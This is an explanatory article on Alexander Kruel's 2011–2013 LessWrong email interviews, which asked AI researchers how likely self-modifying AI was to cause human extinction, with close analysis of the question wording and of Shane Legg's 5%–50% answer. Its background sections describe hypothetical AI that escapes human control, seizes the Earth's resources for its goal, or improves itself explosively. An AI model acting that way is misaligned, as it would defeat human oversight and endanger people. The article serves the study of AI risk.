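# The 2011–2012 LessWrong email interviews asking AI researchers for the probability of human extinction

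## The email interviews and the debate they came from

Between 2011 and about 2013, Alexander Kruel, a layman who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed AI researchers and a few other scientists questions about the dangers of AI and published their replies. One question was how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. The LessWrong index of the series lists thirty-six respondents who let Kruel publish their answers under their names. They include Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, and Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010. A TIME article on Legg cited his interview for his estimate that human-level AI had an even chance of existing by 2028.

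Kruel told the people he emailed that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic ties. IIIM, the Icelandic research institute where one respondent worked, described him in its notice *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* as a self-proclaimed transhumanist (someone who hopes technology will help people overcome their biological limits) and sceptic. On the forum, he called his own view uneducated.

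### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong is a group blog about human reasoning and its errors, started in 2009. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, also worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit he had helped set up in 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Institute argued that an AI able to improve itself could escape human control, and that nobody yet knew how to give such a machine goals that people would find acceptable. Few academics had engaged with the argument. Abram Demski, a doctoral student and later a respondent, told Kruel that almost no one was working on safety.

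The Institute's supporters were unsure how much effort should go into publicity. In May 2011, a month before Kruel began, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell raised this question with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the Institute's concerns seriously. In the conversation, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn answered that tools for dealing with the problem were worth more than awareness of it. Kruel worked independently to raise awareness. He had no post at the Institute, though he said that its staff knew what his emails looked like and that he asked them for help when he could not answer a reply himself.

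A disagreement among people who took advanced AI seriously also shaped the questions. Ben Goertzel, a researcher trying to build general AI, had written an essay arguing that runaway growth in machine intelligence was probable. In the comments he added that the first human-level systems would not be smart enough to improve themselves massively, and that the only people he knew who thought otherwise had links to the Singularity Institute. Kruel quoted this remark while drafting his emails. If Goertzel was right about his colleagues, one of the Institute's more alarming claims had almost no support among the people best placed to judge it.

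### AI in 2011

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and several respondents mention it. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Go was harder for computers. John Tromp, a respondent and a keen amateur player, won a $1,000 bet by beating a program in late 2010, then lost a match to a stronger program about a year later. Google was testing self-driving cars. Each of these systems did one kind of task, and people had designed much of each by hand.

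Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, was still a minority approach and took over only after a decisive win in an image-recognition contest in the autumn of 2012. Daniel Burfoot, a reader commenting on XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), proposed as a milestone a program that could generate pictures of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people. He called the goal "impossibly distant", but ordinary image generators can now make such pictures on request.

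### The ideas behind the questions

Kruel eventually defined human-level AI as AI that is at least roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, though perhaps unevenly so. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a closely related term for a system competent across many kinds of task. Watson, which could answer quiz questions but not play chess, was not an AGI. Paul Cohen, a respondent at the University of Arizona, told Kruel that sixty years of AI had shown that generality is hard and specialisation is easy.

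Programming is on the list because a machine that programs as well as a professional could modify its own program. If one change makes it a better programmer, it can find the next change more easily, and the improvements may compound until the machine is far beyond any human. People on LessWrong called this an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM" for short. Growth could be very fast if each gain in ability leads to another at least as large, but it may level off not far above where it began if the gains shrink or the machine runs short of hardware.

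The argument for this risk doesn't depend on a machine hating people. Kruel's first draft quoted a passage from the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that describes an example from Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field. In it, a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the job. Yudkowsky proposed "friendly AI" as the remedy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the term as an AI that would use its intelligence to improve human welfare, instead of maximising some arbitrary quantity such as the number of paperclips. Provably friendly AI also requires a proof, before anyone runs the machine, that it will act in line with human values. Kruel's phrase "badly done AI" is broader than it sounds, because it covers any AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved harmless.

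A few respondents worked on mathematical models that already defined much of this precisely. The best known is AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, with whom Legg had worked. AIXI is an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and weights each program of length *n* bits by 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighted mixture. No real computer can run AIXI, so researchers study approximations.

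Schmidhuber's Gödel machine deals with self-modification directly. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. When the search finds a proof that some rewrite of the machine's code would raise its expected reward, allowing for its limited computing time, the machine makes the rewrite. The proof searcher is part of the code and may itself be rewritten. To give the machine a good starting point, Schmidhuber suggested a search method of Hutter's that comes with a guarantee on speed. If the fastest program provably correct for a problem takes *t*(*x*) steps on input *x*, Hutter's method takes at most about

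(1 + ε) · *t*(*x*) + *c*

steps, where ε can be as small as one likes and *c* depends on the kind of problem but not on the input. The trouble lies in *c*. The method searches through proofs in order of length, and there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. In his reply to Kruel, Schmidhuber said that almost all imaginable problems are big enough to make *c* negligible, while granting that many real-world problems are not.

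These models are relevant to how respondents understood the questions. Schmidhuber, Legg and Laurent Orseau, who had published on self-modification in artificial agents, could connect the phrase "AI capable of self-modification" to a specific mathematical object. Steve Rayhawk, a reader who suggested that Kruel ask about familiarity with the models, thought that many practitioners could not, because the learning systems they built had a fixed and narrow structure and it would be silly to imagine one redesigning itself. Peter Gács, a respondent known for his work on the theory of computation, guessed that the questions came from the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which he had not read.

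### What Kruel thought

Kruel had donated to the Singularity Institute a few times but still doubted its central scenario. He accepted that the ideal general AI would be a machine that works out the best means to a fixed goal, but he expected such a machine, if it was feasible at all, only after a long series of earlier designs with no great leaps between them. He thought that well before then, automated research tools would give hostile people access to dangerous biology and nanotechnology, and he ranked this risk first. He considered it "pure speculation" that people might stumble on a simple algorithm that then improved itself to vastly superhuman ability, though he thought the idea was worth taking seriously.

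He also thought LessWrong's readers were too quick to attribute magical powers to a future AI. He wrote that a hundred scientists and military strategists sent back to ancient Rome could not easily destroy the empire, even with machine guns, because the Romans would adapt and the ammunition would run out. He could not assess the technical arguments himself, so he sided with the experts, as he did on climate change, while giving the other side enough weight to think its work important. But this required knowing what the experts believed, and in 2011 there were few sources on that.

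At least one reader suspected that Kruel's scepticism had influenced the questions, because an early version asked about a leap to superhuman intelligence within hours or days, while the Institute's side usually allowed for more time. Kruel replied that he had not yet read that debate.

### How the emails worked

Kruel drafted the first email in public, in a post titled "Help: Writing Marvin Minsky", dated 10 June 2011 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum. The draft apologised for intruding, described the Singularity Institute's mission at some length and ended with ten references. Readers told him that the apology was excessive, that the passage on the Institute might bias the answers, and that a founder of the field would find the references patronising. He cut all three. Minsky, the first person he wrote to, never replied.

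The later template is short. Kruel addresses the recipient as a noted expert, says he wants to learn how academics see AGI and its possible risks, and asks permission to publish any answers. He explains that the interview is informal and for a community blog, offers further reading on request, lists the people he has interviewed so far, and asks his questions. The email doesn't argue that AI is worth worrying about, so recipients who did not already know the argument had to work it out from the questions or write back for the reading.

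Kruel, posting on the forum as XiXiDu, introduced the interviews as a way to "raise and estimate" academic awareness of risks from AI. The template mentions only estimating it. The two aims are in tension, because teaching researchers about the risks could change the opinions being measured. When a reader objected that researchers would not understand one of his terms, Kruel replied that it would be interesting to see how they interpreted it, and that the important part was introducing them to the concept.

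He had no fixed rule for choosing people. By his own account, he wrote to well-cited and reputable researchers, everyone he found listed on Wikipedia, people he found by searching for terms such as "AIXI" and "reinforcement learning", authors of papers, and people any of these linked to on their websites. He also took suggestions from readers, which he thought gave him some protection against the charge of cherry-picking, and a few people asked to take part. He included Demski because a LessWrong contributor had said that Demski scared him. Demski wrote brilliant comments, the contributor said, yet had taken paid work on a self-improving AGI. The keyword searches and readers' suggestions probably brought in more people who already thought about general AI than a random draw from university departments would have.

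Kruel said that he published every answer he had permission to publish. He corrected only what he took for obvious typing errors, and after each post went up he asked the respondents to check their text and send corrections. This caught at least one error that Kruel had introduced himself. He had changed Tromp's "Its importance grows" to "It's importance growth", and he then had to post a note restoring the original.

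Later respondents could read earlier answers before writing their own, and some did, so the answers are not fully independent. Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories said he had been enjoying the earlier answers. Peter Bentley of University College London wrote that he agreed with Pat Hayes, whose dismissive replies Kruel had published in the previous group.

Some readers thought the interviews were a mistake. Carl Shulman, commenting on the Schmidhuber interview, warned that unsolicited emails from laymen could put researchers off the subject just before the release of Nick Bostrom's academic book on it (*Superintelligence*, published in 2014). Others welcomed views from outside the community, and one pointed out that the purpose was to learn what academics thought about AI risk, whether or not they were right. The edit history of the series' LessWrong index page, *Interview series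 on risks from AI*, shows that someone added the words "unreflective, poorly thought-out" to the description and that a later edit removed them. Kruel defended himself on *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, saying he had twice asked the forum to refine the questions and had changed them both times.

### Order of publication

Stan Franklin's interview came out on 11 June 2011, a day after Kruel had posted his draft letter to Minsky and four days before Schmidhuber's interview, which is sometimes mistaken for the first. Most of the respondents appeared in four group posts the following winter.

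| Date | Published as | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2011 | Single interview | Stan Franklin |
| 15 June 2011 | Single interview | Jürgen Schmidhuber |
| 2011 | Single interview | Shane Legg |
| 2011–2012 | Single interviews | Richard Carrier, Michael Littman, Abram Demski |
| Winter 2011–2012 | Group post 1 | Brandon Rohrer, Tim Finin, Pat Hayes |
| Winter 2011–2012 | Group post 2 | Nils Nilsson, Peter Bentley, David Plaisted, Hector Levesque |
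| Winter 2011–2012 | Group post 3 | Paul Cohen, Alan Bundy, Pei Wang, J. Storrs Hall, William Uther |
| Winter 2011–2012 | Group post 4 | Michael Dyer, John Tromp, Kevin Korb, Leo Pape, Peter Gács, Donald Loveland, Eray Özkural, Laurent Orseau, Richard Loosemore, Monica Anderson |
| 2012 to about 2013 | Kruel's own site only | John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson; Larry Wasserman; Randal Koene and Alexey Potapov; Mark Changizi; Matt Mahoney; Timothy Gowers |

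Not everyone in the table is an AI researcher. Gowers is a mathematician, Wasserman a statistician and Carrier a historian of the ancient world.

Sources differ on when the series ended. Most of the interviews date from 2011 and 2012, and people often cite the series by those years. Gyrodiot (2020) dates it from 2011 to 2013 in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, a collection of the posts on the forum, which also lists the six interviews, with eight people, that never appeared on LessWrong. The index page gives only a starting year, but its edit history supports the later end date. An editor added the Mahoney and Gowers interviews to the list after adding a link to a blog post by "MIRI", a name the Singularity Institute did not use until 2013.

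## What the extinction question asked and how its wording changed

Kruel reworded the extinction question several times during the series, so two respondents may have given percentages for different questions. In June 2011 he set no time limit and did not define the dangerous AI. By early 2012 he had defined it and added a 100-year limit.

Kruel's first draft to Minsky had seven questions. The first was somewhat leading, asking whether Minsky agreed that people had to take the risks very seriously. In the revision, Kruel dropped that question, cut the list to five and moved the extinction question from fifth place to first. Schmidhuber received nearly the same list.

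### Who received which version

Every version began by asking what probability the respondent assigned to some outcome. The table shows how Kruel described the outcome each time.

| Date | Outcome in the question | Time limit | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | "us being wiped out by badly done AI" | None | Schmidhuber |
| 2011 | "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI" | None | Legg |
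| 2011 to early 2012 | "human extinction as a result of badly done AI" | None | Demski, Rohrer, Finin, Hayes, Nilsson, Bentley, Plaisted, Levesque, Uther, Pape, Loveland |
| January 2012 | "human extinction as a result of AI capable of self-modification" | None | Wang, Hall, Cohen, Korb |
| 2012, after Korb's reply | As in January, with "within 100 years" added | 100 years | Printed above the answers of Tromp, Dyer, Gács, Özkural, Orseau, Loosemore and Anderson |

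When XiXiDu asked Schmidhuber about human extinction, Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months." This was a fair answer because the question had no time limit, but someone with almost any view of the danger could have given it.

A note beneath Legg's version of the question defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering. Anyone who skipped the note would probably have taken "negative" to mean something much milder than extinction. Legg's separate answers to the two parts show that he read it. He chose his own time limit of about a year after human-level AI.

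In the next version Kruel dropped suffering from the question and defined "badly done" as an AGI capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous. He also gave the question as a formula, P(human extinction | badly done AI). Read literally, the formula covers extinction from any cause, including an asteroid, in a world that contains such an AI. In January 2012 he corrected this to extinction "by AI" and replaced "badly done" with its definition. He added "if that is even possible" after "not provably non-dangerous".

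Kevin Korb, a respondent at Monash University who worked on Bayesian reasoning, told Kruel that the question needed a time frame, because the probability that humans eventually go extinct is 1. So Kruel added "within 100 years". He printed the new wording above Korb's answer too, with a note that Korb had not seen it. It is unclear whether the other seven people in that post had seen the time limit when they answered.

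Kruel did not specify when the hundred years begin. If they run from the email, they end in 2112, and Korb gave a 50% chance of human-level AI only by 2200. Someone with his forecast might give a low probability of extinction because an AI built late in the period would have little time to do harm. Counting from the AI's creation avoids this problem.

### Why the question is conditional

A conditional probability, P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming that B happens. Here B is that someone builds a self-modifying AGI without a proof of its safety, and A is that the AGI causes human extinction. The question used this notation from Legg's version onwards, so respondents had to assume the AGI would be built and judge only how dangerous it would be.

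An overall figure would mix that judgement with a forecast of whether anyone will build such an AI. Suppose one researcher is nearly certain that someone will build it but sees only a 0.1% chance that it would kill everyone, while another is certain that it would kill everyone but sees only a 0.1% chance that anyone will build it. Both put the overall risk at about 0.1%, but they should answer Kruel's question with 0.1% and 100% respectively.

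To get from a conditional answer to an overall forecast, one multiplies by the probability of the condition. Take a respondent who answers 1% and gives such an AI a 10% chance of being built this century:

P(extinction by this AI) = P(extinction by it | someone builds it) × P(someone builds it)

= 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

So the 1% answer contributes 0.1% to that person's overall forecast for the century. Other kinds of AI, such as a weapons system that cannot modify itself, could add to the total.

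In the comments on the Schmidhuber interview, the reader Daniel Burfoot told XiXiDu that he put the probability of extinction given badly done AI at 40%, and the probability of human-level AI existing by 2050 at 10%. Those figures imply a 4% risk of extinction from AI by 2050 if all human-level AI is badly done, and less otherwise.

A respondent who ignores the condition gives the product of the two probabilities instead, which is 0.1% in the worked example. A reader who mistakes that for a conditional answer and multiplies it by 10% again will get 0.01%, which is ten times too low. If the respondent had given the AI only a 1% chance of being built, the result would be a hundred times too low.

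Some respondents may well have done this. Tromp replied that he did not expect machines to match people's ability to speed up their own extinction in his lifetime, which is partly a forecast of when capable machines will arrive. Cohen had just said that human-level general reasoning was well beyond anyone's grasp when he answered that the probability, as he saw it at the time, was "near zero". Both answers are consistent with believing that such a machine would be dangerous once it existed.

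Ignoring the time limit tends to raise the answers. Korb's remark that extinction is certain strictly applies to all causes combined, since something else might wipe out humanity before AI could. But even a small risk from AI accumulates if it persists. At a steady 1% per century, the risk over *n* centuries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand.

Donald Loveland, who worked on automated theorem proving, answered before Kruel limited the question to the next hundred years. He put the probability of extinction at "ultimately 95%", because he expected artificial minds to replace humans in the course of evolution. In the same interview he wrote that he felt humans were safe from an AI takeover this century, so his figure would presumably have been far lower with the limit.

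### Faults in the wording

#### "Human-level" as a single scale

William Uther, one of the respondents, objected that Kruel treated intelligence as one-dimensional. Machines already beat people at chess and could drive cars about as well as people, he wrote, but no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. Bentley called "human-level intelligence" a largely meaningless phrase. Leo Pape, a postdoc in Schmidhuber's group, thought it required a body and so expected it to take at least several hundred years. Demski noted that the phrase could mean a child's level or an adult's, and that the difference might be twenty years of training.

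Nilsson replaced the question with his own and gave dates for when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. Several readers liked this, though one wondered whether holding a door open counted as a job.

The fault affects the extinction question less directly, because "human-level" never appeared in it. Demski wrote that self-modifying programs with no safety proof already existed and had few bad effects, so he assumed Kruel meant programs that were also roughly human-level. Someone who took the definition more literally could have been thinking of existing software and given a tiny probability.

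#### "Provably" applied to machines

Korb objected that little is provable outside mathematics. Pape wrote that we cannot prove anything about how even the simplest machines operate, and that air travel would be a lot safer if we could. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, asked what would have happened if someone had told the Wright brothers to make the aeroplane provably safe before building one. He expected an AI's behaviour to depend on its experience as well as its design, so a proof about the design could not show how the AI would behave. J. Storrs Hall compared the demand for proof to requiring someone to prove from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin.

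Laurent Orseau suggested a weaker standard, "provably epsilon-friendly", which would require a proof that the AI's chance of turning unfriendly is below some very small number. He was unsure whether even that was possible.

This disagreement changes which machines the extinction question covers. If nobody can prove a general AI safe, every self-modifying AGI meets the condition, however carefully its makers have tested it. Loveland drew this conclusion, writing that in this sense all AI is badly done AI. If proofs are feasible, the condition covers only machines built without one, which are likely to be more dangerous on average. Kruel acknowledged the difficulty by adding "if that is even possible", but this wording leaves both readings open.

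Richard Loosemore, who wanted to build AGI on the model of human psychology, rejected the condition for a different reason. He thought that a design whose motivation nobody could verify would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. On his view the condition describes something that cannot happen. A conditional probability is normally defined as

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

so it has no value when P(B) is zero. His refusal to give a number was therefore reasonable on his own premises. It would be a mistake to record it as an answer of 0%.

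Demski remarked that the phrase "badly done" "pushes around the probability", because an AI that caused no harm could hardly have been done badly enough to fit the description. Kruel removed the phrase in the January version.

#### The funding question

Kruel also asked how much money was needed, and offered the options "less", "no more", "little more", "much more" and "vastly more". Three of these are increases and only one is a reduction, so someone who picks the middle option, "little more", will look like a supporter of more spending.

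Kruel asked Burfoot about the Singularity Institute's own needs. Burfoot called the phrasing odd and doubted that the Institute could effectively use vastly more money than it had. Kruel asked later respondents about the money required to reduce risks from AI in general, though he still tied the question to their "personal long-term goals", such as surviving the century.

For most of them, he also put the question about money beneath one about whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI. Rohrer replied "No more" to the part about money and Tim Finin replied "No" to the part about importance, so their similar-looking answers address different questions.

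#### Hypotheticals mixed with judgements of plausibility

Kruel's friendliness question assumed that radical self-modification was possible, and people who doubted this tended to dispute the assumption instead of answering the question. A reader of the third group post proposed telling respondents to suppose that in 100 years people could build an AI able to improve itself far beyond human ability, and then asking how important it would be to have made it safe by then. The reader also suggested splitting each hypothetical into two questions, one about how likely the assumption was and one about what would follow from it.

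Kruel thought this would be leading. He answered that if he asked how important it was to make a dangerous AI safe, he could expect an expert to reply "How important is your life to you?" He wanted to learn whether researchers accepted the hypothesis at all. The reader replied that in that case Kruel should ask about it directly, without mixing it with a question of value.

Kruel's complaint about the sample question is fair, but it doesn't address the proposal to split the questions, which he never adopted. As a result, nobody was asked for the probability that someone would build an unproven, self-modifying AGI, the second factor in the multiplication above. The nearest substitute is the dates respondents gave for human-level AI, but these also assume that no catastrophe halts progress and that politics and economics go well, which Korb called unrealistic. Multiplying the probability implied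 by a respondent's date forecast by their extinction answer will therefore tend to overstate their overall estimate, even if every human-level AI would meet Kruel's condition.

### What Kruel changed and whether the answers improved

Rayhawk suggested one of the early additions, a question on whether respondents knew the formal theories of ideal AI, including AIXI and Gödel machines. He wanted to see whether opinions about risk correlated with knowledge of this work, and he hoped the question would act as a "conceptual speed bump" for practitioners who thought only of narrow learning systems. He admitted that a scientific survey would need to control for the question's influence on the other answers.

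Readers disagreed about this question's effect. One hoped it would show researchers that Kruel was an informed correspondent, but another warned that even open-minded machine learning specialists thought AIXI silly. Kruel put it last, where it could do little to slow down people who answered in order. He sent Uther a softer version that asked how much he had read on the subject. Uther replied that he knew of all the theories and that their lesson was that AI is hard. Loveland had not heard of Hutter before the email and thought the work looked interesting to pursue. Too few people answered to test Rayhawk's idea about knowledge and opinion. Kruel left the question out of the January 2012 list.

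That list had six questions. Kruel had removed the ones on funding, awareness and how AI compared with other dangers. He replaced "human-level" with "roughly as good as humans" and named the four fields, from science to programming. He had tried other wording on Uther first, including "efficient cross-domain optimization competence", LessWrong jargon for being good at achieving goals in many fields. Uther left that question blank, but found a companion question about automated science much clearer than one about human-level AGI.

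A reader of the third group post thought that dropping "human-level" had improved the answers a lot. The dates people gave offer some support for this. In the last three group posts, seven people answered the old wording, and only Nilsson, who rewrote the question first, gave all three years of a 10/50/90 forecast. Seven of the eleven who answered the new wording gave all three. But six of those seven were already working on general AI or writing about it, and such people, including Legg and Demski, had been willing to give dates under the old wording.

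The answers to the extinction question show no such gain. In the same three posts, two of the seven people asked the old version gave a percentage for extinction, as did two of the eleven asked the new one, or three if Cohen's "near zero" counts. Kruel kept the word "provably" in this question, and Korb and Loosemore both objected to the premise it introduced.

He did take the word out of the friendliness question, after a reader complained that researchers would not know what he meant by it. The new version asked how important it was to research the risks before trying to build such an AI. The fourth group post has four answers to each version. Three of the four people who were asked the old version discussed whether friendliness was achievable or provable, and Gács called it an impossible task. Korb, Tromp and Anderson, who were asked the new version, said how important they thought the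 research was. The sample is tiny, but the answers to the new version are closer to what Kruel wanted to know.

Kruel changed the wording once more after the researchers in the group posts had answered. A reader of the fourth group post pointed out that "roughly as good as humans" still suggested a machine that matched people skill for skill, and Kruel agreed to add "or better, perhaps unevenly", which made the description a minimum standard. The index page on LessWrong and Gyrodiot's collection both give this final wording, so neither reliably shows what Nilsson, Korb or most of the others were asked. The text printed with each interview is better evidence, except for the time limit added in the fourth group post.

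### The dispute in the wiki's edit history

The editor who called the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out" on its LessWrong wiki page gave a reason in the edit history. The entry is confusingly worded, with several negatives, but its complaint was that Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions likely to make respondents disdain the subject. Whoever removed the words replied that the community had had a chance to refine the questions before the interviews started and could suggest improvements at any time.

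The history does not show who the editor was in either case. Kruel may have reversed the edit himself, since he created the page and made a similar argument in a comment under his username on LessWrong's talk page, but there is no proof.

He held two rounds of consultation, so the charge that he took no care is wrong. But the second round came only in January 2012, after Schmidhuber, Legg and Nilsson had answered. On the talk page he also called the questions "neutral and to the point". That is harder to accept for the funding question, which had three options for more money and one for less.

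## How to read Shane Legg's answer of 5% to 50%

Shane Legg was one of the few respondents who had already written at length about machines more intelligent than people when Kruel emailed him in 2011. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), proposed measuring a machine's intelligence by how well it does across a wide range of environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. He won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize for it and then worked alongside neuroscientists at University College London. Legg recounts in *From academia to industry* that he left academia in 2010 to co-found DeepMind, which set out to build artificial agents with general intelligence.

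Kruel's introduction to the interview mentioned Legg's thesis, his prize and his work with Hutter, but not DeepMind, so readers in 2011 would have taken him for an academic theorist. People now usually cite him as a founder of a leading AI company. He already had a stake in the subject when he replied, because he was trying to build the technology he ranked as the century's greatest risk.

Legg was already worried before the interview. David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described a talk that Legg gave to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009. On his last slide, Legg set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, in which work on friendly AI was not ready in time.

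### The reply, clause by clause

Kruel had asked for the probability of "negative" consequences of badly done AI, defining "negative" in a note as extinction. Legg replied that it depended a lot on how one defined things, then said that human extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part. That statement has no time limit and does not single out AI. Someone who thought AI harmless could agree with it, since no species lasts forever.

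Next he noted a "big difference" between two meanings of the question, extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He gave figures only for extinction within a year: "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg's figures cover about a year, starting when something like human-level AI exists. If people lost control of AI gradually and died out thirty years later, that would not count. His probability of extinction from AI over a longer period must be at least as high as his one-year figure, but he didn't say how much higher.

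It is less clear whether Legg kept the condition that the AI be badly done. Kruel had not yet defined the phrase, and Legg's restatement mentions only "something like human level AI". The more natural reading is that he was answering the question as asked, so his figures apply only to badly made AI. But he may have meant any human-level AI, which would make the figures more pessimistic, because they would allow for a 50% chance of extinction however carefully the AI was built.

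Legg's answer about self-improvement suggests one reason his range is so wide. He expected that the team who understood a human-level machine would first scale it up well beyond human ability, and that the machine would then probably improve itself. He couldn't say how fast this would go: "Could be very fast, could be impossible". Even a theoretically optimal algorithm might gain less and less intelligence from each increase in computing power.

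A machine at human level would probably have to gain a great deal of ability to kill everyone within a year. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if growth is that fast and close to zero if it isn't. Someone who cannot choose between a 10% and a 100% chance of fast growth then gets

0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, or 1.00 × 0.50 = 50%.

Legg gave no such derivation. But the sum shows how not knowing one step can produce a tenfold gap in the result.

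Legg was more definite about suffering, the other half of the question. He thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently", and because he didn't think anyone would deliberately design a machine to maximise suffering.

### Why the range is not a confidence interval

Legg's answer, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", is not a point estimate, a confidence interval or a credible interval. A point estimate is a single best figure, and he gave two. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and Legg had no data on past human-level AIs. A credible interval is a range in which a person believes the answer lies, with a stated probability. Legg gave no probability that the answer lay between his two numbers, and he didn't use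 the word "between".

Legg knew how to give a proper interval when he thought he had one. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, an annual review of his predictions, he put the most likely year for roughly human-level AI at 2025 and the expected year at 2028, with a "90% credibility region" of 2018 to 2036 (Legg, 2009). He said he reached these figures by trying to quantify his beliefs more systematically.

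Carl Shulman criticized even that interval in the comments. He argued that being 90% sure of an 18-year window required explaining why equally able people disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that the few people he had asked who followed both neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that his choice of whom to ask was probably biased. About Tenenbaum he wrote, "Let's hope that he's right." Legg thus defended a narrow range for the date of human-level AI against informed objections, but offered nothing comparable for extinction.

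Legg gave a range, so any single number taken from it depends on how the endpoints are averaged. The midpoint of 5% and 50% is 27.5%. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by multiples, is about 16%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds (1 to 19 and 1 to 1) and converting back to a probability gives about 19%. His reply gives no reason to prefer one of these methods.

Some argue that Legg must have had a single probability even though he gave a range. On the standard Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, and a person who is unsure which of two probabilities is right should average them, weighted by how plausible each seems. If Legg found 5% and 50% equally plausible, his probability was 27.5%. Others answer that a single figure is too precise when evidence is this thin, and that a person can reasonably hold a range of probabilities. The Bayesian argument is stronger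 when someone has to act, for instance by deciding how much to spend on safety. But readers can't use it to calculate Legg's probability, because he didn't give any weights.

Legg's "maybe" leaves room for figures below 5% or above 50%, such as 2% or 70%. His reply does convey that he saw no grounds for calling the risk negligible, which agrees with his ranking AI first among the century's dangers. Such figures have not become much firmer since. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the remark that people who give odds of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling".

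### The overall probability it would imply

Legg also estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Multiplying each of these by 5% and by 50% gives a rough range for the probability that human-level AI arrives by that date and kills everyone within a year of arriving.

| Human-level AI by | Legg's probability | Overall risk at 5% | Overall risk at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
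| 2018 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 50% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 2050 | 90% | 4.5% | 45% |

The table depends on two assumptions that Legg never made. The first is that every human-level AI counts as badly done. If he expected only half of them to be badly done, each overall figure would halve, and the risk by 2050 would be 2.25% to 22.5%. The second is that the danger is the same whenever the AI is built. An AI built in 2045, after decades of safety research, might be much less dangerous than one built in 2018.

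Legg's date forecast, like the others in the series, assumed that nothing would halt progress, so his actual probability of human-level AI by 2050 was presumably below 90%. That would lower the total probability of extinction, but the chance of extinction more than a year after the AI's arrival would add to it.

Legg gave no overall probability of extinction from AI because Kruel didn't ask for one. To give one, he would have needed to estimate how likely people were to build AI badly, and he had just said that he didn't know the risk if they did. The range of 4.5% to 45% is a calculation by those who cite it, not Legg's estimate.

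### His other answers

Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen "a close second". He added that he knew little about pathogens, so his expertise covers only the AI side of the comparison.

When asked whether researchers should make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI, Legg described a chicken-and-egg problem. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and certainly not on how a human-level AI would work, so it was unclear how they could make one safe. He thought they could usefully address some theoretical questions, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

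A reader objected that understanding a kind of machine is not the same as trying to build one, and that researchers could map out a range of designs and check that it was safe before building anything within it. That order of work is reasonable, but it may not have been practical in 2011. Nobody could say which range of designs would contain the first AGI, and the large language models that now dominate the field did not exist.

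Legg thought that reducing the risk needed "much more" money, but that money alone would achieve little and might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and he expected serious study of AGI risk to "remain fringe" until people took seriously the idea that human-level AI might arrive within their lifetimes.

His own company's experience supported this for a while. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, agreed to work only part-time. The man had already published on AGI safety, but he feared that giving up his other research would damage his career.

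Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he called greater awareness a double-edged sword. He worried that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. This was the most awkward of his answers for Kruel, who hoped to raise awareness.

### How others have quoted the answer

Journalists found the interview in early 2014, when Google bought DeepMind and agreed to set up an ethics board. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, from a site about New Zealanders abroad, is typical. It quotes Legg's sentence about eventual extinction, which the writer thought more fitting for "a ranting survivalist", and then his remark about the number one risk of the century. These come from separate answers, and putting them together suggests that Legg expected AI to wipe out humanity this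 century. The writer left out "I don't know", both percentages, and the contrast between a year and a million years. The headline also refers to computers in general instead of AI.

Three years later, NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, reprinted from Business Insider, did better. It gives the question with its odd definitions and quotes Legg's answer up to his mention of a million years. Readers therefore learn that the time limit matters, but not what he said about the year after human-level AI.

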